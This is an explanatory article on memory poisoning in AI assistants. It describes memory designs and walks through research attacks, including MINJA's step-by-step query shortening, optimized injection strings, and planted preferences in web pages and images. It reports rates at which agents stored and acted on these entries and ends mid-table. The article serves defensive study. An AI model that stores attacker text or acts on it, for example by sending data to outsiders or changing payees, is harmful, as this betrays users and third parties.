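# Memory poisoning in language-model assistants, and what review, expiry and isolation can do about it

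## What is an assistant's long-term memory, and what does it mean to poison it?

Memory poisoning is an attack in which someone gets a false or malicious entry into the notes an AI assistant keeps about its user and its past work. The entry then influences later conversations in which the attacker has no part. The attack is possible only because developers have added such notes to systems that otherwise keep none.

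### Why a model needs a separate memory

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces a continuation. It works from its weights, which are numbers fixed by training and unchanged by conversations, and from the text it is currently given, called the context window. Each session, meaning one conversation or task, starts with an empty window. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement episodic. An agent (a model that can also use tools, such as e-mail or a file system) receives a task, works on it, answers and resets. They point out that the reset is convenient for safety, because nothing that happened last month can do harm if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised.

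An assistant that forgets everything between sessions is much less convenient for users. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks about dinner another day and is offered chicken. Longer context windows don't solve this. The windows the paper lists range from 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to at least 10 million, but months of conversation outgrow any limit, and a remark about diet is easy to lose among hours of talk about programming. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds the more basic objection that a bigger window improves recall within a session, but its contents don't carry over to the next one.

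### The memory cycle

Products therefore add a memory store outside the model and run a cycle around it: write, store, retrieve, use. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, have a compact notation for the cycle. In one session the user submits an input $U = (q, d)$, where $q$ is the request and $d$ is any material that comes with it, such as a web page or an attached file. A memory writer $W$ selects what to keep from the exchange and adds it to the store $M$:

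$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In a later session the user submits a new input $U'$. A retriever $R$ picks entries from the store, and the model $G$ generates its answer $y$ from the new input and those entries together:

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

These equations show most of the problem. The writer works on $d$, which the user often did not write. The second equation does not include that old document, so the model receives the entry without its source.

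The union sign is a simplification, because it only adds entries, while many real systems also merge, reword or delete them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, leaves the form of the update open for this reason. The entries vary too. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts about the user or the world, records of past actions and their results, and procedures, which are steps that the agent loads and follows. They consider procedures the most dangerous target, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does.

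### How the designs differ

In the simplest design, the model saves facts itself by calling a tool during the conversation. ChatGPT's "saved memories", launched in April 2024, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature relied on strong cues, such as a user asking the assistant to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes memory from past chats without anyone asking, and in 2026 it built a new memory system on that process. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists possible sources that include past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, where other people wrote most of the text in a user's inbox.

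Other products use a separate memory manager. In the original Mem0 design, described by Chhikara and colleagues, one model call reads each new pair of messages, along with a running summary and some recent messages, and extracts candidate facts. A second call compares each candidate with the most similar stored entries and chooses one of four operations: add, update, delete or do nothing. In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the second call, so its current algorithm only adds entries and never overwrites old ones. The assistant that talks to the user does not control what such a manager keeps. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the manager also runs on its own schedule, after the assistant has read the document.

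*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores memories as linked notes, an idea taken from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping small cross-referenced index cards. Each note holds the original content, a timestamp, and keywords, tags and a description that a model generates. When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours, uses a model to choose which of them to link to it, and may then rewrite the old notes' keywords, tags and descriptions based on the new one. One bad note can therefore change how the system describes and finds existing good notes.

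Graphs store information in smaller pieces. In Zep's *Graphiti*, an open-source system, the nodes are people, products or concepts, and the edges are facts that connect them, each with a period of validity. When newer information makes a fact outdated, the system ends that fact's period of validity but doesn't delete it. Each fact also links to the raw material it was drawn from. This link is an example of provenance, a record of where a memory came from.

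Letta handles its most important memories differently. Its design goes back to *MemGPT* (2023), which copied from operating systems the technique of moving content in and out of a limited working memory. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes a core block as a section of text that the software places in every prompt, without a search. The agent can edit the block unless a developer has marked it read-only.

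The last design loads every memory at once, so $R$ returns all of $M$. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as their example. This design fits ChatGPT's older list of saved memories better than the current product, which OpenAI describes as choosing which available information is relevant to a response.

A system that chooses which entries to load usually relies at least partly on similarity search. A small model turns every entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds the new request the same way, scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, $\frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q||e_i|}$, and loads the $k$ entries with the highest scores (Xu and colleagues mostly used $k = 10$). Because the score measures only resemblance to the request, a false entry on the right subject scores as well as a true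 one.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority to instruct the model. Dash and colleagues explain that it works because a language model processes everything it receives as one sequence, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside an e-mail, a web page or other material that the assistant reads for the user.

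Memory poisoning means getting a false or malicious entry into an assistant's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. An attacker using ordinary prompt injection has to get the text into the context window every time, whereas a poisoner needs only one successful write to memory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an e-mail containing a false claim that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that falls for it may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the request as a user preference and apply it to every invoice from then on.

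Injection is a common way to poison a memory, but an attacker can also present a false statement, with no command in it, that the writer keeps because it looks useful.

Memory poisoning differs from two older attacks that are also called poisoning. In training-data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, which alters the model's weights and so can affect everyone who uses it. Memory poisoning leaves the weights unchanged. The second older attack corrupts a document collection that a model consults, such as a company's manuals, in a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation. Such a collection is fixed until someone edits it, whereas a memory store grows as the assistant works, and the memory system may reword the attacker's text when storing it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also separates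 attacks on persistent memory from attacks like PoisonedRAG, which plants malicious documents for a retriever to find. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because memories and documents are retrieved in much the same way.

### One false preference, from web page to recommendation

In a harmless example, a user asks her assistant in March to summarise a blog post about hiking in Madeira. Her request is $q$, and the post, $d$, contains a passage its author aimed at the assistant's memory writer, $W$. The summary is fine, and she closes the window. Meanwhile, $W$ has added an entry to $M$ that lists Larkmoor Travel, an invented company, as the one she prefers to book with. The entry is stored alongside true ones about her diet and home town.

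In April she opens a new session and asks for help planning a week in Lisbon. The blog post is no longer in the context. Her question about planning a trip closely resembles the entry about booking trips, so $R$ loads the entry and $G$ recommends Larkmoor, perhaps adding that this suits her usual preference. If she had asked about a spreadsheet, similarity search would probably not have retrieved the entry, but a design that loads every entry would still have given it to the model.

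In the April session, the assistant does what its makers built it to do, so nothing looks like an attack. In OpenAI's demonstration of memory, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore using a user's stored preferences for wildlife photography, quiet dinners and hotels with strong air conditioning. A preference planted by an attacker has the same form as these.

For the attack to work, the write, the retrieval and the use all had to succeed. Pulipaka and colleagues give each step an indicator that equals 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define end-to-end success as the expected value of the product, $\mathbb{E}[I_{\text{inj}} \, I_{\text{ret}} \, I_{\text{use}}]$. Experimenters often report the steps separately. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content gets into memory, the retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the system loads a stored poisoned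 entry, and the usage rate is the share of sessions with the entry loaded in which the assistant behaves as the attacker wanted. A high rate for one step can make an attack look much stronger than it is. With made-up rates of 80, 50 and 50 per cent, all measured on the same mix of cases, only one attempt in five succeeds from start to finish.

### Who the attacker can be

Whoever wrote the Madeira post has little access to the assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues assume that such an attacker cannot see the model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the contents of the memory store, and takes no part in later sessions. The attacker controls only some text that the assistant will read. Yang and colleagues allow even less, a single insertion into one tool result. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an e-mail could therefore attempt this attack.

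Another user of the same assistant is better placed to poison its memory, since that person can talk to it directly and as often as they like. Lin and colleagues cite MINJA, a 2025 attack that plants malicious records through ordinary queries alone. These records can harm other people only if their sessions read from the same store. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study as a stronger threat model, but some products offer them. Letta's documentation, for example, explains how to attach one memory block to several agents.

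An insider or intruder with direct write access can put records straight into the store, without getting the assistant to write them. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumes this kind of access, and Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with under 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned. Dash and colleagues object that the assumption does not fit many real deployments. The figure shows that a retriever can find poisoned records even when they are a tiny share of the store, but it does not measure how often a malicious web page would get the assistant to write one.

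### What sets the problem apart

Lin and colleagues identify three properties of long-term memory that checking one conversation at a time will miss. The first is persistence, meaning that an assistant can recall a poisoned entry in any number of later sessions. The second, which they call statefulness, is that the store to be protected keeps changing, and a cluster of slightly biased entries can shift an assistant's behaviour before any one of them looks suspicious. The third is spread, through shared stores, messages between agents and the data that agents pass to tools. Spread can also happen inside a single store. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may write a record of its action, and Yang and colleagues count that record as a new carrier, separate from the original.

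Developers have three broad controls against memory poisoning. Review is any check, by software or a person, on whether an entry may be stored, kept or passed to the model. Expiry removes entries after a set time, and a milder version, decay, lowers their weight as they age. Isolation keeps memories in separate compartments so that one user's entries never appear in another user's session.

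## How does a planted instruction get into memory and resurface later?

An attacker without direct access to the memory store can still poison it by talking to the assistant or by leaving text where the assistant will read it. Researchers have tested both routes, and their attacks fail at different stages.

### Planting records by talking to the assistant

Some agents store finished tasks as worked examples, each consisting of a request and the reasoning steps that answered it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the few examples with the most similar requests and shows them to the model, which tends to follow their pattern. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, built the MINJA attack on this tendency. Their attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads replies but can't edit the store or tamper with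 anyone else's requests. Their only assumption about the system is that it keeps all users' tasks in the same store.

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A. A useful memory record would pair a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B's file. The model has no reason to make that link itself, so the attacker asks about A and appends a false explanation of why B's file is the right place to look. The agent repeats this explanation as its first reasoning step, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step. The agent then looks up B, and the system stores the question and the reasoning together.

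That record isn't much use yet, because its question contains an odd explanation that no real user would type. So the attacker asks again with a little less of the explanation. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example, and the model fills in the missing part by imitating it. After four or five rounds of cutting, the question no longer contains the explanation, but the answer still contains the bridging step. The store now holds innocent-looking questions about A whose answers lead to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records among the closest matches and copies their reasoning.

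Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, each running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and on a medical-records agent running on GPT-4. For each pair of names or items they wanted to swap, they sent 10 or 15 attack requests, mixed in with requests from ordinary users. The shopping agent keeps a task only if the user who requested it judges it successful, but the attacker makes that judgment for the attack requests.

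The injection rate, the share of attack requests that produced a malicious record, averaged 98.2 per cent and exceeded 95 per cent in every set-up. The attack success rate averaged 76.8 per cent and varied much more, with 57.0 per cent for swapping patients on GPT-4 and 98.9 per cent for swapping products on GPT-4o. The success rate is the share of victims' later requests on which the attack succeeded, measured after all the attack requests had been sent, whether or not each one had worked. It already includes failures to write or retrieve a malicious record, so multiplying it by the injection rate would count the writing failures twice.

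The stores in these tests were small, and one attack worked less well when the store was larger. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, while the rate for the shopping agent on GPT-4o barely changed. The paper dates from March 2025 and tested models that are now old, so its percentages are mostly of historical interest. Its more durable finding is that someone with no special access can get the agent itself to write the malicious record, in the same form as its genuine ones.

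The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one message. Most of the message is a passage full of words typical of a topic, such as health, so that the memory system files it under that topic and retrieves it when anyone asks about it. The rest is a short string that pushes the model towards an output the attacker has chosen. The attacker can't know which other memories will surround the string or how deep in the prompt it will end up, so Tian and colleagues optimised it over many artificial prompts, placing it at varying depths. This requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for open-weight models but which an outsider attacking ChatGPT or Claude is unlikely to have.

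The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with a memory system called MemoryOS. Once MemoryOS retrieved the planted message, the model gave the attacker's output 76.6 per cent of the time. But it retrieved the message for only 46.5 per cent of later queries on the topic, so the attack succeeded for 35.6 per cent of them. The same string, reused on MemGPT, worked 48.6 per cent of the time after retrieval and 18.1 per cent overall. Three older methods, one of them a direct written instruction, never worked on MemoryOS.

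The string doesn't transfer easily to other models. The version optimised for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had no effect on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter ones, although optimising on two sizes at once raised success after retrieval to 64.2 per cent on the 14-billion model. The string also has to be stored nearly word for word, and Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that keep the original text. An attack that relies on meaning can still work after rewording. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts a write as successful if it preserves the information that serves the attacker, whatever the wording.

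### Planting entries in what the assistant reads

The most detailed test of poisoning through documents and web pages is by Pulipaka and colleagues (May 2026). They built 700 pairs, each consisting of a realistic document and a false memory for the assistant to store about its user. The documents came from 15 sources, including news, court cases, e-mails and program code. In 500 pairs, the false memory had what they call a behaviour goal, meaning it concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, such as a favourite brand or an invented debt. The other 200 had action goals, meant to change how an agent uses its tools, for example by making it send exported files to an outside address.

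The researchers wanted one reusable wording that would get any such memory stored from any document. They used Kimi K2.5 to generate wordings and critique the failures, tested the wordings on GLM-4.7-Flash, and used two Claude 4.5 models to choose the final wording. None of the six models they later attacked was used in this search.

Each model faced the attack twice, once saving memories itself and once with a separate memory manager doing so. The injection rates, in per cent, were:

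| Model | Behaviour goals, model saves | Behaviour goals, manager saves | Action goals, model saves | Action goals, manager saves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

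These rates are for assistants without the extra defences that Pulipaka and colleagues also tried. The attack's wording made a large difference to some models. When the models saved memories themselves, a cruder attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, got behaviour goals into memory less than 5 per cent of the time on the two GPT models and never on Sonnet 4.6. It still worked in more than 60 per cent of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

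Using a separate memory manager lowered every rate in the table. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that the attack then succeeds only if the assistant includes the planted content in its reply and the manager decides to keep it. Changing only the manager's model changed the injection rate by a factor of 2.6.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, especially on action goals. When nothing reached memory, most models had answered the user's question and ignored the planted text. Sonnet often told the user that the document contained an instruction it would not follow, which alerted the user that the document was hostile. It gave this warning in 61.2 per cent of the failed attempts on action goals when it controlled the memory tool, compared with 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

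The differences in the table reflect both the models and the software around them. GPT-5.5's injection rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it documents and memory tools in the format used for Claude or Gemini, so part of its weakness comes from that software. Sonnet stayed fairly resistant on action goals even in more permissive set-ups, and they take this as a sign that its training helps. They also had to reconstruct some of the products' formats from leaked or inferred prompts. As a check, they took some attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the live websites. The false memory was stored in 24 of 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Kimi K2.6. These counts confirm that the problem exists in the products, but they don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed, because the ones tested were already known to work.

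Images can also carry the instruction. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model than any in the table, inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. An image on a seller's web page asked the agent to remember to rank that seller's product first in future, although it was the lowest-scoring candidate. The agent stored the rule in 52.5 per cent of runs. In 40.0 per cent of all runs, a fresh session without the page then made the choice the attacker wanted, compared with 2.5 per cent after a harmless image. The same instruction as text succeeded only slightly more often, at 42.5 per cent. The test was small and used one model and specially built pages, but it shows the attack working from start to finish on a model released after the Pulipaka experiments.

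### Why the entry comes back at the right moment

The attacker who wrote the Madeira post in the previous section's example didn't need to know when the reader would next plan a trip. Similarity search retrieves the entry when a request resembles it, so the same feature that makes memory useful also makes the planted instruction resurface at the right time for the attacker.

An attacker can word the false memory to match later requests more closely. Pulipaka and colleagues collected plausible requests on the subject and had a model rephrase the memory many times. They kept the version with the highest average similarity to those requests, provided a second model judged its meaning unchanged. They needed a reasonable guess about what people ask, but no access to the victim's memory store or future conversations.

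To measure retrieval and use, they put false memories into the store themselves instead of relying on the attack to write them. Some models rarely stored anything, so the attack alone would have produced too few cases to study. Sonnet 4.6, for example, had stored only about 15 of the action goals. They sampled 200 goals of each kind and followed half with a later request on a related subject and half with one on an unrelated subject.

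The study's main retrieval test used a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, instead of similarity search. The model read the new request and the stored memories, then selected the memories that looked useful. Across the six assistants' sets of memories, it selected the false behaviour memories 90 to 95 per cent of the time for related requests and 3 to 8 per cent of the time for unrelated ones. It selected action memories 94 to 98 per cent of the time for related requests and 13 to 18 per cent of the time for unrelated ones.

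Similarity search was less selective. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it with an embedding model, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, on stores of 40 to 60 memories. When the five best matches were loaded, behaviour memories came back for at least 90 per cent of related requests and 3 to 6 per cent of unrelated ones. When fifteen were loaded, the rate for unrelated requests rose to between 34 and 44 per cent. This is roughly the rate expected from choosing fifteen entries at random, which would be 25 to 37.5 per cent for stores of this size. A search that always returns a fixed number of entries will include poor matches when there are too few good ones.

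Action memories came back for 98 to 99 per cent of unrelated requests, even with only five entries loaded. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the general resemblance between requests to an agent and memories about how it should work. A note about how to export files, for example, may look relevant to almost any office task. In an agent that uses similarity search, a planted instruction may therefore be in the context nearly all the time, even when its own subject has not come up. Whether it does harm then depends on the model.

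### Why the model treats it as ordinary context

A planted entry resurfaces without the document it came from, and Dash and colleagues point out that systems don't verify the origin of stored entries. The entry may also return in a more trusted position than it started in. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested conversations with every memory loaded, they placed the memories in the system prompt, which also holds the developer's standing instructions. A sentence from a stranger's document therefore reached the model as background information about its user.

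Pulipaka and colleagues call the resulting failure contextual assimilation. The model answers the user's question but treats the false entry as a real preference or constraint. This doesn't require the model to choose the attacker's wishes over the user's. For instance, models often treated an invented health condition or money problem as a firm requirement and reshaped their advice around it.

This also helps explain why the subject of the later request matters so much. When the false memory was already loaded and the request was related, the usage rate for behaviour goals was 42 per cent on GPT-5.4, 54 on GPT-5.5, 69 on Sonnet 4.6, 78 on Kimi K2.6, 83 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the request was unrelated, the rate was between 0 and 6 per cent for all six models. These figures count any influence a judging model detected, however weak. Across related and unrelated conversations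 together, 21.0 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers showed some influence and 16.0 per cent showed strong influence. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the shares were 45.5 and 38.0 per cent.

To test action goals, Pulipaka and colleagues ran each model as an agent in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and checked whether it carried out or attempted the planted action. On related tasks, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 60 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89 per cent, and the other four models in 79 to 83 per cent. On unrelated tasks, the models did so in 6 to 17 per cent of runs.

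In these results, memories meant to leak private data were among the hardest to get stored, presumably because they look more dangerous than a note about a favourite brand. But once they were stored and loaded, every model, including Sonnet 4.6, acted on them at a higher rate than on any other category. Models that are cautious about saving a memory evidently aren't always as cautious about using it.

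*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between immediate and delayed attacks. In a simulated tool environment, GPT-5.4 carried out a planted harmful instruction in 3.7 per cent of cases when the attack had to work within a single request. The figure was 35.2 per cent when the instruction was stored in memory and triggered by a harmless later request. The average over seven models rose from 8.8 to 32.4 per cent. Rates for the memory attack ranged from 3.7 per cent on Qwen3.5-Flash to 80.2 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. The other models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. A model's resistance to ordinary prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to delayed attacks.

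Li and colleagues also planted false details that contained no instruction but that a later task would rely on. When the details were in memory, the attack succeeded in 40.7 per cent of cases on average. In one example, where the false detail was in the conversation history, the user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but deleted the product whose ID the attacker had supplied. Checking whether the user had requested a deletion would not have caught the error.

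A successful attack does not necessarily disrupt the user's task either. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both OpenClaw and Claude Code on cases such as an expense summary in which a retained rule changes who gets the reimbursement. After an agent had kept a rule planted in outside content, it followed the rule in 59.4 to 76.4 per cent of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 55.7 per cent of later tasks across the four combinations, the agent followed the rule and formally completed the user's task without odd behaviour such as looping or contradicting itself.

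### From stage rates to the chance of harm

For one attempt and one later session, the three stage rates multiply as follows:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{written, retrieved})$$

In an invented example, the success rates are 90 per cent for writing the instruction to memory, 90 per cent for retrieving it on a related request, and 60 per cent for using it. About 49 per cent of attempts then succeed (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486), although no single stage has a rate below 60 per cent. If retrieval falls to 5 per cent on an unrelated request and the other rates stay the same, under 3 per cent succeed (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.027). Selective retrieval nearly removes the risk in that session, even though nobody has noticed that the entry is false.

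Pulipaka and colleagues calculated such products for five of their six models, leaving out DeepSeek V4-Pro. With the language model selecting memories, the shares of attempts that succeeded from start to finish, in per cent, were:

| Model | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
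| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 66.0 | 3.0 |

The models rank differently on overall attack success than on writing false memories. On related behaviour requests, GPT-5.4 stored 94 per cent of the false memories and Sonnet 4.6 only 72 per cent, but the attack succeeded more often on Sonnet because it made more use of the memories it stored. On action goals, Sonnet's refusal to write the memories protected it almost completely. The injection rates used to calculate overall success are close to those for models that save their own memories. Overall success would probably be lower if a separate manager wrote the memories.

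Headline figures often leave out the earlier stages. The best-known result from this work is that poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. In the preprint's abstract, Pulipaka and colleagues give this as a share of successful retrievals, which agrees with their results for related tasks. In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, they give the same range as a share of successful injections, which is a larger group. The 60 per cent figure is for Sonnet 4.6, on which only 3 per cent of attempts at related action goals succeeded overall.

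The same caution applies to the other experiments. Wang and colleagues' figure of 59.4 to 76.4 per cent covers only cases where the agent had already saved the rule. Their main test also made saving it easier, since the user's task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got a second prompt if it hadn't saved one. In Li and colleagues' test, agents given a planted instruction wrote to memory in 84.1 per cent of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4 per cent.

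Multiplying rates can mislead when they come from different sets of cases. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on unrelated action tasks, the selecting model retrieved only about 12 of 66 stored memories, and Gemini acted on 41.7 per cent of those. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the same 41.7 per cent to similarity search, which retrieved all 66, and estimated an overall attack success rate of 27.5 per cent. But the selecting model had retrieved the 12 that looked relevant to the task, so Gemini was probably more likely to act on them than on the others. When Pulipaka and colleagues loaded every memory into the context, Gemini acted on 10.6 per cent of them, for an overall rate of 7 per cent, which seems a better estimate for similarity search.

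These products each cover one later session, but a stored entry may be able to take effect in many. In the invented example, an entry that is in the store has a 54 per cent chance of taking effect in each related session. If sessions were independent, the chance that the attempt had succeeded at least once after three related sessions would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.46³), or about 81 per cent. After twenty unrelated sessions, it would be about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, because real sessions aren't independent, and a model that ignores an entry once may keep ignoring it. Still, Li and colleagues found a strong effect when they gave failed attacks one more chance in a fresh session. Among planted instructions that Qwen3.5-Plus had written to memory, the share that had worked rose from 41.0 to 85.6 per cent, without the attacker adding anything. On Qwen3.5-Flash, it rose from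 8.5 to 18.3 per cent.

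## What decides whether a poisoned memory lasts and is acted on?

The calculations for repeated sessions assumed that a poisoned entry stays unchanged in the store. Real memory systems keep adding and merging entries, and each session's new entries compete with the old ones in searches. The long-run harm depends on how the system stores and finds the entry, what else is in the store, whether the entry gets copied, and what it contains.

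### One poisoned result, then ordinary work

Yang and colleagues built the MemoryDojo benchmark to follow a single poisoned observation through a long run of normal tasks, called a trajectory. Each task is a separate session, but the agent's files, accounts and memory carry over to the next one. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of the 155 trajectories, 93 stay within one of these areas and last 3 to 35 sessions, and 31 mix all four and last 5 to 60. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed ones but start with about 48 earlier conversations in memory.

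In the main tests, the researchers plant text only once, in one tool result during the first session. The text is meant to make the agent do one specific thing in later tasks, such as transferring ten dollars to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

Four of the five memory systems tested appear in the first section: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta and Mem0. The fifth, Memora, stores extracted facts with links to full records of the sessions they came from.

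To express lasting harm as a number, Yang and colleagues count successes across all the later sessions. Suppose run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions and the poison enters in session $t_{0,j}$. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later session $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a set of runs $D$, they define two kinds of reach:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} \mathbb{I}\Big[\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t} \ge 1\Big] \qquad \text{BRT} = \frac{\sum_{j \in D}\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_{j \in D}(T_j - t_{0,j})}$$

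BR is the share of trajectories in which the attack worked at least once after the first session. BRT is the share of all later tasks in which it worked.

They also record the share of later sessions in which the memory system loaded any poisoned material. Unlike the retrieval rate used so far, this share includes runs in which nothing reached the store. They trace any loaded poison to its entry. If the entry dates from the first session, they call this persistence. If a later session created the entry, or rewrote an honest one so that it carries the poison, they call it propagation.

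Each system faced a plain planted text and then a version tuned for that system. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did the tuning. It had a description of the memory system, tried out wordings on separate made-up tasks, and learned at which stage the failed attempts had broken down. The results below are for the single-area trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. Each cell gives the percentage before and after tuning:

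| Memory system | Later sessions that loaded poison | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 89.8 → 93.4 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 → 30.6 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 64.9 → 72.2 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
| Memora | 86.2 → 92.8 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

The plain text affected every system, in 14.5–45.7 per cent of trajectories. Tuning raised the range to 30.1–71.0 per cent.

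Tuning made the attack less likely to work in the session where the agent first read the text, but more likely to work in later sessions, on all three systems. In that first session, the untuned text worked in 21 to 25 per cent of runs. After tuning, the figure fell to 19 per cent for A-MEM, 10 per cent for Mem0 and 4 per cent for Graphiti. A developer who tests only the first session could therefore wrongly conclude that tuning makes the attack less dangerous.

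### Why the memory systems differ

Four of the five systems stored at least part of the planted text in over 95 per cent of runs, so most of the differences between systems arise after the text is stored. A-MEM keeps much of each session's text in a note and searches those notes directly. Memora can find a harmless fact, follow its link to the original session record, and load the poison along with that record. Both systems gave the model poisoned material in more than 85 per cent of later sessions.

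Graphiti stores the session record too, but its search returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store contained the planted text word for word, but none of the facts the search returned mentioned it.

Mem0 is the exception at the writing stage. It uses a model to extract facts from each session, and at least part of the plain text survived this step in only 60.8 per cent of runs. Once the text was stored, Mem0 seems to have loaded it nearly every time. It was loaded in 56.7 per cent of all later sessions, which is about 93 per cent of those in runs where writing succeeded, if those runs were about as long as the others. The agent then acted on only 14 per cent of what it was shown, perhaps because extraction had weakened the instruction.

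In Letta, the plain text affected 16.7 per cent of trajectories and 15.3 per cent of tasks. If the affected trajectories were of roughly average length, the agent must have carried out the attack in about nine of every ten later tasks in them. The same calculation for Graphiti gives about three in ten. Letta's core memory probably explains the higher rate, since the software places core memory blocks in every prompt but includes other entries only when a search retrieves them.

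The choice of model also matters. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, Letta loaded the tuned poison in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1 per cent of tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti loaded it in 38.1 per cent of sessions and the attack worked in 0.3 per cent of tasks. With the same model on Memora, the attack worked at least once in 85.0 per cent of trajectories. Yang and colleagues had tuned the texts against GPT-5.6-Luna, so some of the lower figures for other models may only reflect wording that was less effective on them. Even so, A-MEM and Memora had high task-level reach on all four models tested, and Graphiti had the lowest reach on each model.

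Finally, a poisoned entry does less harm when the agent moves to another subject. In the mixed trajectories, A-MEM loaded poison in 82.0 per cent of tasks inside the area the attack targeted and 66.0 per cent of tasks outside it. But the agent acted on the poison in 27.3 per cent of the inside cases and only 5.4 per cent of the outside ones. A-MEM's search did little to keep poison out of unrelated tasks, so most of the protection came from the model not following instructions irrelevant to the task.

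### How honest entries crowd out a poisoned one

A new memory store has few entries, so a poisoned one faces little competition. The 31 trajectories with earlier conversations test what happens in a store that someone has been using. Yang and colleagues ran each of them four times, once for each area the attacker might target. Here are the percentages without and with the earlier conversations:

| Memory system | Later sessions that loaded poison | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
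|---|---:|---:|---:|
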